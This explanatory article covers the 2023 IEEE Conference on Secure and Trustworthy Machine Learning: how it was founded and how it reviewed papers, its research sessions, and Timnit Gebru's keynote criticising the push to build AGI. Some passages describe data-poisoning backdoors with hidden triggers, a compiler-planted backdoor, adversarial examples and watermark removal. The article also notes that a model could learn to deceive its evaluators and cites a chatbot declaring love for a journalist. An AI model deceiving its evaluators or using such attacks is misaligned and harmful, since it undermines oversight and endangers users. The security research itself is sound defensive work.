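# SaTML 2023: the first IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, and Timnit Gebru's keynote on AGI and eugenics

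## What was SaTML 2023, and who founded it?

The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) is an annual academic conference on the security, privacy, fairness and robustness of machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The first, SaTML 2023, ran from 8 to 10 February 2023 at the Hilton Raleigh North Hills in Raleigh, North Carolina. The IEEE (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers), a professional association that runs many computing conferences, published the proceedings, and the table of contents lists 40 papers (IEEE, 2023).

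Zico Kolter and Jacob Steinhardt gave keynotes on technical subjects. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the social harms of AI, gave the other keynote, "Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through AGI", in which she opposed any attempt to build AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do most or all intellectual tasks, though definitions differ in ways that matter to her argument. Her argument also concerns AI safety, which here means research and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Neither term appears in the conference's call for papers, IEEE SaTML's *IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, where the nearest topic is "securely and safely integrating ML into systems". Most work in secure and trustworthy machine learning concerns existing models and how they fail.

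### What machine-learning security studies

Ordinary software security largely involves finding mistakes in code. A machine-learning model can be attacked even if its code is flawless, because its behaviour depends on its training examples and the inputs it later receives, and an attacker may be able to manipulate either.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In the standard illustration, an attacker takes a photograph of a pig, works out which tiny changes to the pixels raise the model's score for "airplane", and makes them all at once. The model then labels the picture an airplane, while a person still sees a pig. Kolter showed this example in Raleigh, according to Arthur's *Reflections on SaTML 2023* (2023), a blog post by researchers at an AI company who presented a paper at the conference.

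Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Wyllie (2024), in *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*, describes a well-known version that used a small Hello Kitty logo. The attacker adds the logo to the corner of a training image and changes the image's label to one they choose. A model trained on such images learns to connect the logo with that label. Once the model is in public use, the attacker can add the logo to a new picture and force the same answer. Researchers call this hidden trigger a backdoor. Ordinary testing can easily miss it, since the model may do perfectly well on pictures without the logo.

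A model can also leak information about its training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of its cancer patients and lets outsiders query it. An outsider who can tell from the model's outputs that a particular person's record was in the training data has learned that the person had cancer. This is called a membership inference attack. Rights holders can also use this technique. Wyllie reports a tutorial by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye of Imperial College London on using it to detect copyrighted documents in the training data of language models.

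Machine unlearning, which the 2023 call lists under privacy, means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. If one of the hospital's patients withdraws consent, the hospital can delete the file, but the model's internal numbers still reflect it. Training a new model on everyone else's data is sure to remove that influence, but it is slow and expensive for a large model. Researchers therefore look for shortcuts, and for ways to check that a shortcut has removed the data's influence.

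The strongest claim a researcher can make for a defense is certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no input change within a stated limit alters a model's output. The guarantee does not cover larger changes or changes of another kind. Models also fail without an attacker. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, as when a system trained on daytime photographs has to work at night.

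The conference's topics also included fairness, accountability, transparency and interpretability (the study of how a model reaches its outputs). These fall under "trustworthy" in the conference's name. A lender's model can resist every known attack and still treat one group of applicants worse than another, or reject people without anyone being able to tell them why.

### The founders and the gap they saw

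Nicolas Papernot, then an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, co-created the conference, according to his biography in the university's *The Role of Randomization in Trustworthy Machine Learning*. This was an announcement for a seminar on 1 February 2023, a week before the Raleigh meeting. The biography doesn't name another founder. The likely candidate is Patrick McDaniel, who supervised Papernot's doctorate at Pennsylvania State University. Papernot (2022) listed McDaniel and himself as co-chairs of the program committee, which reviews submissions and picks the papers, when he announced the conference to a machine-learning mailing list on 20 May 2022 in *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

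McDaniel brought an existing network. He lists himself as director, since 2018, of the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, a National Science Foundation project that joins Penn State, Stanford, Berkeley, San Diego, Wisconsin and Virginia. Researchers from five of those six universities had papers in the 2023 proceedings, though departments that large might well have had papers there without the center. He also chaired the IEEE's technical committee on security and privacy, which sponsors SaTML 2027, from 2014 to 2016.

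The two wanted to fill a gap between security and machine learning, and Papernot worked in both fields. At the time he was an associate chair of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, and an area chair of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers who studied how to attack and defend models had to send each paper to one field or the other. In his announcement, Papernot said one aim of the new conference was "a unified, coherent scientific community" devoted to building trustworthy systems. Two years later, at the second edition, he told Wyllie that the community he and others had begun to assemble at workshops and at machine-learning and security conferences now had "its own home".

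The seminar Papernot gave that week in February helps explain the motive for the conference. In the abstract, he blames the fragility of machine learning largely on the lack of security considerations in the design of its algorithms. He calls this unacceptable because society must be able to trust machine learning and hold it accountable. His example was randomisation, the deliberate use of chance inside an algorithm, which had worked well for protecting the privacy of training data but had failed to make models more robust. Someone who follows only privacy research or only robustness research would miss one of these results, which is a fair argument for bringing both groups to the same conference.

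Penn State's *NSF Student Travel Grant for 2023 IEEE Conference* describes SaTML 2023 as "the first stand-alone conference" on the vulnerabilities of machine-learning systems. The claim probably came from the organisers, since the rest of the description follows Papernot's announcement almost phrase for phrase. It is plausible if one stresses "stand-alone", because the community already had workshops attached to other events. The $15,000 grant from the National Science Foundation paid for 15 graduate students based in the United States to attend. The organisers promised to reserve at least a quarter of it for under-represented groups, in which they included first-time conference-goers.

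Industry attendees included people from Nvidia and Intuit, according to Arthur. Arthur's group, also from industry, found the event more practical than usual and not dominated by the big technology companies, though this is one group's impression.

### How the organisers chose papers

Authors had until 22 August 2022 to register an abstract and until 1 September to submit the paper. The program committee was to answer by 15 November. IEEE SaTML invited submissions in three categories:

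- Research papers, of up to 12 pages before references and appendices, had to present new work, evidence or ideas.
- Systematization of knowledge (SoK) papers, of the same length, organise and test what a research area already knows instead of reporting a new method. An author could clarify the ideas of an established area, support or challenge a long-held belief with compelling evidence, or propose a new taxonomy.
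- Position papers, of at least 5 pages, argue for a view on a matter of broad interest to computing, typically a non-technical one.

In the call for papers, the organisers' description of position papers promised that controversial issues "will not be avoided but be dealt with fairly". They asked authors to support their positions with facts or principled arguments, define fundamental concepts and compare alternative approaches. The promise applied to papers that went through review, and the organisers set no such conditions in the call for keynotes, which are invited talks. The promise is therefore evidence that they welcomed argument about the social side of the field, but it doesn't show that anyone vetted what a keynote speaker would say.

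Review was double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers were not told each other's identities. Authors left out their names and institutions and referred to their own earlier papers in the third person. To prevent anonymity from damaging the science, the organisers told authors to keep any reference a reader would need. They also let authors post papers online, give talks about them and disclose security vulnerabilities to vendors during review, so a determined reviewer could often have found out who wrote a paper. Forbidding disclosure to vendors would have been worse, because companies would have had to wait months to learn of vulnerabilities in their products.

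A stricter rule applied to papers that another conference had already rejected. Authors had to attach the reviews from the most recent rejection, anonymised but otherwise unedited, and explain how they had dealt with them. Anyone who tried to evade this, for instance by changing little but the title, risked rejection without further consideration. Peer review depends partly on luck, so an author who keeps resubmitting an unchanged paper will sometimes get more lenient reviewers. Compulsory disclosure makes that harder, but a new reviewer who begins by reading an old rejection may find it difficult to judge the paper independently.

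After the first reviews, authors and reviewers exchanged anonymous messages during a rebuttal period. The organisers wanted authors to focus on factual errors in the reviews and on the reviewers' concrete questions, and allowed new results that helped settle an open point. The committee could then accept the paper, reject it, or invite a major revision. Acceptance could depend on small changes, which a committee member called a "shepherd" would check. For a major revision, authors received a detailed list of what the reviewers expected and had a limited time to do the work, after which the same reviewers decided whether to accept the paper. Accepted papers were to appear open access in the IEEE Computer Society's digital library, and at least one author of each had to present it in Raleigh, with exceptions for visa problems and other hardship.

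The program committee also decided the best-paper award, with advice from a steering committee. IEEE SaTML reserved the award for work that "significantly challenge[s] the state of the art".

### Later editions

The conference has met every year since. The second edition took place in Toronto from 9 to 11 April 2024, co-chaired by Papernot and Carmela Troncoso of the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne. It published 34 papers, six fewer than the first, and had a competition track for open problems in the field. As in Raleigh, the talks covered a mix of subjects. According to Wyllie, Somesh Jha spoke on watermarks for AI-generated text and images and how to remove them, and Inioluwa Deborah Raji spoke on auditing AI systems and the people their failures hurt most. Eleanor Clifford, also in Wyllie's account, presented a backdoor that inspecting the training data would never reveal, since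 an attacker plants it in the compiler, the program that translates a model's code into machine instructions.

The 2025 conference took place in Copenhagen from 9 to 11 April, with Konrad Rieck as chair, according to his research group at TU Berlin. Its proceedings ran to 1,026 pages in two volumes (IEEE, 2025), up from a little over 700 pages in 2023. The rules had also changed. Under that year's call, IEEE SaTML's *3rd IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, each paper first received two reviews, and the chairs could then reject it if they saw no path to acceptance, which spared the committee some work. Authors could use language models to prepare their papers if they described their methods thoroughly and took responsibility for every word and figure.

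By then, the call no longer listed accountability and transparency among its topics, although it did list fairness and interpretability. The description of position papers had also lost its sentence about controversial issues. These changes may not mean much, because the organisers had cut the whole description from a long paragraph to a few lines, which still mentioned "societal impact", and they have never presented the list of topics as complete.

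The fourth edition met at the Technical University of Munich from 23 to 25 March 2026. Its program chairs were Rieck and Rachel Cummings of Columbia University, who had a paper at the Raleigh conference, according to *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026), a page from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD. The fifth will be in Reykjavik in early May 2027. Authors will hear the committee's decisions on 16 December 2026, according to IEEE SaTML's *5th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2026), which still describes the conference's purpose in the words of 2022, as helping to develop a "unified, coherent scientific community".

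## What research was presented, and what did the technical keynotes say?

The 40 papers in the proceedings fall into nine sessions, according to the IEEE's table of contents:

| Session | Papers | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity at inference | 9 | Adversarial examples and defenses against them |
| Privacy | 5 | Leaks of information about training data |
| Verification | 5 | Mathematical guarantees, including certified robustness |
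| Fairness | 4 | Unequal treatment of groups |
| Distributed and collaborative learning | 4 | Training on data that several parties hold |
| Interpretability and explainability | 4 | How models reach their outputs |
| Model governance | 4 | Unlearning, model theft and private use of models |
| Integrity at training time | 3 | Data poisoning and backdoors |
| Responsible AI | 2 | Whether a model suits its purpose and serves human values |

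The two integrity sessions and the verification session had 17 papers in total, so attacks and guarantees against them took up the largest share of the program. In one of the two papers on responsible AI, Arthur's team argued that general definitions of human values are flawed when they ignore the setting in which people use a model.

### Robustness in the laboratory and in practice

Kolter opened the conference with *Robustness in Machine Learning*, an hour-long retrospective on five years of research. According to Arthur, Kolter discussed a proposal he had heard many times, that researchers should stop defining robustness by the worst case, meaning the most damaging input an attacker can find. Instead, they would define it by how well a model copes with distribution shift and the other problems that practitioners care about. Kolter responded with the picture of a pig that a model labels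 an airplane. He argued that recognising an object is a very basic task, and that researchers should try to build models that can do it even under attack.

Arthur's team, who attended the talk and also presented a paper at the conference, questioned whether people really want technology to mimic humans so closely. They preferred specific tools for specific, useful purposes. This objection doesn't quite answer Kolter, because even a tool that only sorts photographs has to recognise a pig, and his example shows such a tool failing at its one job. A more serious challenge to him is whether anyone mounts these attacks outside a laboratory.

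Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) took up that question on the same day in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. An attacker can use a gradient to find which small changes to an input will move a model's output fastest in a chosen direction, and many of the attacks researchers study depend on it. The idea for the paper came from a seminar in July 2022, where industry attendees kept saying that "real attackers guess". The group searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI-related harm, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

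They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, a deep-learning system that looks for websites built to trick people into giving away passwords and other sensitive information. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, so human experts had to check them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The group looked closely at a small subset of the rest and found techniques known for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues also published screenshots of 100 of the evasive pages so others can check this reading.

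However, the sample of uncertain cases would have missed any page that made the detector confidently wrong, which is what a skilled attacker would aim for. The incident database is also limited to what people noticed and reported. The speakers acknowledged the gap in their slides, where they asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Another case is Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, such as sending many test messages to learn what gets through. Deep learning matters most in the last layer, which few events reach. An attacker has to pass every layer and gets little feedback, because the filter doesn't respond at once. Fooling a single model in an experiment is therefore weak evidence that the same attack would beat the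 whole system.

The other case was a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last. The third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually judge an attack's efficiency by its number of queries, and by that measure the winners were almost twice as efficient, though they may have put in much more work. Query counts don't include hours worked, and the order of submission is only a rough guide to them.

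The group also reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They classed 88 as adversarial machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. Only half of the papers had public code. Apruzzese and colleagues asked researchers to:

- model threats to the whole system and not only to the model inside it;
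- count the full cost of attacks and defenses, including people's time;
- publish their code, and treat the errors others find in it as lessons and not as grounds for blame.

They also asked companies to cooperate, for instance by paying outsiders who find flaws and publishing outlines of how their systems work. When costs are counted, a defense can be worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, since they are more common.

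The argument is still unsettled. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that detect intruders in computer networks, cites Apruzzese's group as saying there is still no concrete evidence that real intruders use gradients to evade detection. In the laboratory, worst-case robustness remains unsolved. One prominent defense cleans an input with a generative model before classifying it, but researchers have recently shown that an attacker can use the cleaning model itself to fool the classifier.

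### Remedies with side effects

Machine unlearning is a remedy for people who want their data removed, and SISA is one of its best-known methods. The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. Bourtoule and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, introduced it as a way to avoid retraining a whole model after each deletion. It works in four steps:

1. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each.
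2. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice.
3. To answer a query, the models vote, and in the simplest version the majority wins.
4. When someone asks for deletion, the developer finds the shard and slice that hold the record, goes back to the copy saved before that slice, and retrains that one model from there without the record.

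If the record is in the second slice of the second shard, for example, only the second model needs retraining, and its training on the first slice can be kept (*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, 2022). Compared with retraining from scratch, Bourtoule's group measured speed-ups of 4.63 times on a dataset of shopping records, 2.45 times on photographs of house numbers, and 1.36 times on ImageNet, a large and varied image collection. The method needs extra storage and loses some accuracy. The group found that accuracy fell as the number of shards or deletion requests rose, and that adding shards reduced accuracy most on complex tasks.

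In *No Matter How You Slice It*, Korbinian Koch and Marcus Soll found that this loss falls on minority classes, which are categories with few training examples, such as rare diseases.

An invented example shows why. A hospital has 10,000 images, 100 of which show a rare disease, and divides them at random into 20 shards. A single model trained on all the images would have 100 examples of the disease, but each of the 20 models trained on one shard has only about five, and about two of those models have no more than two. Suppose that each model therefore recognises the disease only 40% of the time but gets common images right 80% of the time. If the models make their mistakes independently, a majority will be right on 99.7% of the common images but only 13% of the rare ones. Voting corrects occasional errors, but it makes the result worse when most of the models are usually wrong. Real models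 share many of their mistakes, so the true gap would be smaller.

Changing the slices can't fix this, because slicing only affects the order in which a model receives its shard's data. Putting all 100 rare images into one shard doesn't help either, since the one model that could recognise the disease would have one vote in 20. According to *Intelligent techniques Lecture12*, a set of university lecture slides, performance on under-represented classes drops significantly however one slices the data, and the standard techniques for unbalanced data don't transfer well to SISA. The slides' example is a collection of skin-lesion images in which rare classes make up less than 5% of samples. They also describe attempts to fix the problem by giving more weight to the votes of better models.

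So a hospital that uses SISA to honor some patients' deletion requests may diagnose other patients less well. Average accuracy could hide this, because rare cases hardly affect it. Anyone who uses the method should measure accuracy for each class separately, before and after deletions.

Algorithmic recourse is another remedy that can burden other people. It involves telling someone rejected by an automated system what to change to be accepted. A bank might tell an applicant that saving 10% of monthly income, instead of 8%, would have secured the loan. Most methods look for the smallest change that reverses the decision. *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (Altmeyer, Giovan and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when many people follow such advice and the bank then retrains its model.

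The smallest change puts an applicant barely across the model's dividing line, where its predictions are least certain. The bank grants the loan and adds the applicant to its training data as a good borrower. If many applicants make such changes, retraining shifts the line to accommodate them, and the next group needs even smaller changes. After several rounds, the bank is lending to more people, who are less creditworthy on average. It may respond by ending its advice, which hurts later applicants.

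The group simulated 50 rounds of this. In each round, 5% of the people on the wrong side of the line received and followed advice, and the model was then updated. They tested several ways of generating advice and three types of model on four artificial datasets and three real ones, two about credit and one about house prices. They measured performance with the F-score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases. On artificial data in which the two classes overlapped, even the best existing method of advice lowered the model's score by about 5 to 10 percentage points, and the original and retrained models disagreed on up to nearly 25% of individuals. On one of the real credit datasets, the score fell by more than 10 points on average.

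Their remedy is to change what the search for advice minimises. The usual search balances two quantities: how far the model still is from saying yes, and how much the applicant has to change. Altmeyer's group added a third:

*distance from approval + λ₁ × cost to the applicant + λ₂ × cost to everyone else*

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of the terms. One version of the third term penalises advice that would make the existing model less accurate. Another pulls applicants towards the average of those the model already accepts. A simpler option advises people to aim for a 90% predicted chance of approval instead of 50%. On the artificial data, all three reduced the drift at least as well as the best existing methods. The benefits were less clear on real data.

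The simulation assumes that everyone follows the advice and that the bank treats everyone who does so as truly creditworthy. Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are strong. The second matters more, because a bank that waited to see who repaid before adding them to its training data would catch much of the error. The remedy also makes the advice harder to follow, which shifts some of the burden back to the applicant. Arthur's team left the talk asking who should carry the risk. Altmeyer's group thought everyone involved should share it but did not say in what proportions. The decision boundary can also move against applicants. According to *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, a later NeurIPS paper, people who follow the advice may be rejected again when they reapply, because following it no longer secures approval from the retrained model.

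### What a model predicts, and how it works inside

Altmeyer's loop begins when the bank confuses a model's approval with the ability to repay. Coston, Holstein and colleagues (2022) treated this kind of confusion as a general problem in their systematization paper, *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. They borrowed the idea of validity from the social sciences. A model is valid if it predicts what its designers think it predicts. For example, a court may want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the available data record only arrests. Police arrest some groups more often than others for crimes that those groups commit at similar rates, so a model can be accurate about arrests but quite inaccurate about crime.

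Coston and colleagues sorted the threats to validity into three groups. The first is a mismatch in the target, as with arrests. The second is a mismatch in the attributes, where the inputs have no plausible connection with the outcome. Their example is predicting criminality from photographs of faces. The third is a mismatch in the population. A lender knows who repaid only among those it approved, so it can't assume that its model works equally well for everyone who applies. Earlier research on police stops in New York had shown that a model could have equal error rates across groups among the people police stopped, but clearly unequal ones among the city's residents as a whole.

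Child welfare is a less obvious case. Hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and want to know what will happen to a child if they do nothing. But past data show what happened after staff had decided whether to investigate. Where an investigation led to help for the family, the child may have done well. A model trained on those outcomes will rate similar families as low-risk, which will steer staff away from investigating families who would benefit.

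To catch such problems, the authors sketched a set of questions for an agency to answer before it builds anything. For one of them, staff describe what they would ask an oracle that knew the future, such as whether a child will suffer harm in the next year. The agency then compares this with what its data contain, such as whether anyone calls the hotline about the child again within six months. A neighbour may call when nothing is wrong, or nobody may call when a child is being harmed. Repeat calls are also more common for poor families and families of colour, whatever the real risk.

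A flawed proxy can still be useful. The paper cites research on a screening tool in Allegheny County that scores children's risk of being removed from home. Children with higher scores were also more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries. This is evidence that the tool measured something about harm, though it may not have measured all the harm that matters.

The questions were preliminary, and the authors had not yet tested them with agencies. An agency that had already decided to buy a tool could answer them in a way that justified the purchase. The authors suggested independent review but acknowledged that reviewers have their own biases. Still, they were right to ask first whether a model predicts the right thing, because checking its fairness achieves little if it doesn't. Coston has continued this work in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026). Discriminant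 validity concerns whether a measure distinguishes what it is meant to capture from something related, such as neglect from poverty.

Validity concerns what goes into a model and what comes out. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, surveyed more than 300 works, with a focus on methods for understanding what happens in between. They sorted the methods by the part of a neural network that each helps to explain:

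- weights, the numbers that training adjusts;
- neurons, the small units that the weights connect;
- subnetworks, groups of neurons that perform a task together;
- latent representations, the patterns of activity that stand for an input inside the network.

They also separated methods that make a network easier to understand during training from methods used afterwards, such as switching off a neuron. If the neuron specifically detects dogs, the network should then get worse at recognising dogs. That drop in performance is better evidence than the neuron being active when a dog is in the picture. But some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a simple explanation of what one does may be incomplete or wrong, and attackers can exploit such neurons.

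Räuker and colleagues, surveying their own field, called the status quo "largely unproductive". In a summary for the forum LessWrong, *A survey on over 300 works about interpretability*, they complained that researchers often present their best examples and treat a tool's output as a conclusion when it is only a hypothesis. They wanted tests of practical use, such as whether a tool helps people rediscover a flaw that someone has planted in a network. They had no established benchmark to point to, which made their criticism hard to act on.

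Of the five papers, this one has the most direct link to AI safety. The summary calls safety the survey's "key focus", although the survey was written for AI researchers in general. It argues that a test set shows only how a model behaves on the examples in it. A model could pass while relying on a harmful bias, or after learning to deceive the people who evaluate it. Inspecting the network might reveal this before anyone depends on the model. The survey also mentions the risk that a better understanding of networks could advance dangerous capabilities faster than people learn to oversee them.

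Steinhardt's keynote, "Aligning ML Systems with Human Intent", dealt with a related problem. A developer can train a system only on something measurable, such as examples of human text or people's ratings of answers, which may differ from what the developer wants. According to Arthur, Steinhardt showed how aligning a system to what people think is human can be flawed. Arthur's team added that such flaws were starting to show, citing "romantic Bing", the Microsoft chatbot that had declared its love for a journalist. The example is probably theirs, not Steinhardt's, because the press reported the story a few days after the conference.

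Coston and Steinhardt were both concerned with the gap between what people can measure and what they want, Coston in public agencies and Steinhardt in chatbots. Coston's group accepted that the right response might be not to build the system. Arthur's team thought that most technical conferences never ask whether to build a system at all, and that Gebru asked this directly in Raleigh.

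## What did Timnit Gebru argue in her keynote?

Timnit Gebru became known for research on algorithmic bias, including Gender Shades, a study with Joy Buolamwini that found commercial facial-recognition systems much less accurate on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In December 2020 she lost her post as co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In 2021 she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

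Her keynote presented joint work with Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian who once belonged to one of the movements the two criticised. In a later conversation with Torres, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalls approaching Torres about a paper on how eugenic thought influences the effort to build AGI. She had expected an indirect connection and was surprised to find what she considers a direct one.

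The most detailed account of the recorded talk is *Robots are Racist*, in which Mike Solana, an opponent, goes through it step by step to mock it. He doesn't name the venue, but the title he gives matches the Raleigh recording. Gebru also spoke on the subject at Stanford University on 15 February 2023 and, under the same title as in Raleigh, at Middlebury College on 24 April. Listeners there took notes that fill in much of the reasoning, though she may have changed the talk between events.

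### The argument in outline

1. AGI has no agreed definition, and people describe it much as they would a god.
2. Its promoters promise utopia if the project goes well and warn of apocalypse if it goes badly.
3. These hopes descend from the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, through later programmes to improve humans by technology.
4. Seven overlapping ideologies, which Gebru and Torres call TESCREAL, carry these hopes into the AI industry.
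5. The promised utopia would serve a few people, at the expense of many others.
6. Nobody can properly test a system meant to do anything, so trying to build one is inherently unsafe.
7. Engineers should therefore give up on AGI and build tools for defined tasks.

Gebru's engineering argument for her conclusion rests only on the claims that AGI is undefined and can't be tested. She uses the history of eugenics to explain why anyone wants to build it.

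### An undefined system

According to Solana, Gebru began by admitting that she had only recently realised that people in her field cared about AGI. When she looked up the term, she found descriptions of a "very smart" machine that "can do anything for anyone in any environment". This sounded unpredictable to her, and she couldn't see why anyone would build it. The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023) reports that she asked at Stanford why people would attempt "some undefined system that kind of sounds like a god".

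Macalintal (2023), a student who heard the Middlebury talk, reports in *Learning from Timnit Gebru* that Gebru compared several definitions of AGI. They included those of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet that standard by doing most office jobs well and still be far from able to do anything for anyone in any environment. Two engineers who both say they are building AGI may therefore disagree about when they have finished and what they would have to check before deciding.

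### Utopia, apocalypse and two waves of eugenics

At Stanford, Gebru described "paradise engineers" who promote AGI as a way to end human suffering forever, and others who fear that humans will lose control of it. She thinks the two groups share one outlook, and in the Truthdig conversation she cited the history of the leading AI companies as evidence. In her account, alarm about someone else's AGI keeps leading people to start another company that tries to build it. DeepMind set out to build AGI with money from Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then published *Superintelligence*, which presented both utopia and catastrophe as possible outcomes. After Google bought DeepMind, Musk and others founded OpenAI to ensure that AGI would benefit humanity. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, with hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists.

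Eugenicists also hoped to perfect what they called the human stock and feared that it would degenerate. Gebru and Torres divide the history of eugenics into two waves. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper they eventually published, the first wave began with Francis Galton's work after Darwin and declined in the 1970s. Its supporters tried to change how common certain traits were over many generations. "Positive" eugenics encouraged people with favoured traits to have more children, and "negative" eugenics prevented people judged unfit from having any. In Raleigh, Gebru cited the sterilisation of Black people in California, which continued into the middle of the twentieth century. At Middlebury, she stressed that eugenics was not just a Nazi programme and did not end with the Second World War. *Learning from Timnit Gebru* (Canonigo, 2023) records that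 prominent statisticians, physicians and scientists had shaped it.

Second-wave eugenics relies on technology that might improve a person within a single generation. Torres describes it as a response to the genetic engineering of the 1970s, while Jaiswal dates its supporters to the 1990s. Canonigo and Macalintal associate negative eugenics with the first wave and positive eugenics with the second, but Jaiswal writes that the first wave included both kinds and that the main change was in the method.

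Transhumanism connects the two waves. As Torres explains the reasoning, if breeding or technology could produce the best possible human, there was no reason to stop short of a superior species. Globaia dates the word to 1957, when the biologist and prominent eugenicist Julian Huxley popularised it, and the organised movement to the late 1980s. Gebru links transhumanism to AGI through Ben Goertzel, co-author of what she calls the first book on AGI, from 2007. She says he wanted AGI in order to create beings beyond the human. At Middlebury she spoke of scientists who would leave "legacy humans" behind.

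Gebru also compared transhumanists to the first eugenicists. At Stanford she said that transhumanists have to decide what counts as an enhanced human, and so they rank people as the first eugenicists did. In Raleigh she called IQ tests "quite racist" and brought up a racist email that Bostrom wrote as a student in 1996. *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* (Torres, 2023) had discussed the email about two weeks before the conference. Bostrom has apologised for it. Gebru also accused Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, of implying that racial minorities are less intelligent, though Solana says the text she cited argues the opposite.

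### The seven ideologies

The acronym began as a way to save space. Torres says that whenever the draft mentioned Bostrom, it had to explain that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the extropian movement, expected the singularity, had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and had helped to found longtermism. Other people needed similar lists. TESCREAL stands for:

- Transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves radically, for instance with new senses or indefinitely long lives, in the definition of Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critic of the label.
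- Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, which grew up in the early 1990s around Max More's Extropy Institute.
- Singularitarianism, a version of transhumanism centred on the singularity, the point at which an AI that keeps improving itself quickly leaves human intelligence far behind.
- Cosmism, which in Goertzel's modern form adds the goals of colonising space and re-engineering the universe itself, and which has a Russian ancestor from the late nineteenth century.
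- Rationalism, here the project of a present-day community, with Yudkowsky as a leading figure, that tries to reason and decide better by correcting for bias.
- Effective altruism, the attempt to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with the money and time available.
- Longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics, or, in Torres's stronger version, nearly the only thing that determines their value.

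Gebru acknowledged in the Truthdig conversation that people in the last few groups don't have to be transhumanists. She thought all seven shared a utilitarian wish to maximise some quantity of value. Torres replied that someone can belong to several of these groups without being a utilitarian, but that utilitarianism had heavily influenced the groups.

Longtermism shows how maximising can make almost any present need look small. Torres cites an estimate that 10⁵⁸ people could live in the part of the universe we can reach. If every possible future person counts as much as a living one, a project that raises the chance of that future by only one in 10⁴⁰ has an expected value of 10¹⁸ lives. That is hundreds of millions of times the number of people now living in what development researchers call multidimensional poverty, which is about 1.3 billion.

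In Solana's account of the Raleigh talk, Gebru applied this reasoning to AGI. If AGI would make it possible to simulate trillions of happy people, failing to build it denies them a life, and building it becomes a duty. She had heard the same reasoning used as a warning more than ten years earlier, when someone back from an effective altruism conference told her that even a minute chance of a superintelligent machine killing everyone made preventing this the most important work in the world. Both arguments use the same arithmetic, which helps explain why she and Torres call the utopia and the apocalypse two sides of the same coin.

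### Who gains and who pays

At Stanford, Gebru asked, "My question is, utopia for whom?" In Raleigh, she warned that if OpenAI did manage to replace everything with one system, power would become extremely concentrated. One of her examples at Middlebury was medicine, where rich people would keep their doctors and poor people would have to take their problems to the machine. She also said that such a machine could not solve some problems. For example, it could not help people displaced by climate change, because the causes lie in how societies burn fuel and distribute power.

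She also listed harms that other people already suffer. Gallop (2023), in *Learning from Timnit Gebru*, noted three from the Middlebury talk: companies take data without permission, large models damage the environment, and workers abroad moderate horrific material for little pay. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru mentioned a Kenyan worker who had filtered ChatGPT's outputs. He said that after five months he had lost his family because of his mental state. She called the TESCREAL outlook a secular religion that suits billionaires, because it makes saving humanity in the far future their task and treats racial discrimination in their own factories as a minor concern.

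In Raleigh, Gebru used translation as her example from the AI industry. Solana reports that she criticised Facebook for marketing that claimed to have solved translation for all languages, when its results in several Ethiopian languages were still poor. She contrasted it with Lesan, a small company that works on such languages, which she said was doing excellent work but couldn't get funding. This is probably because investors who believe that one giant model can already handle every language have little reason to pay for a small model that handles a few. At Middlebury she made a similar complaint about money flowing away from small organisations that specialise in African languages. Lesan's case also helps illustrate a remark that Arthur's team took away from Raleigh, that even the perception that someone has achieved a form of AGI can be harmful.

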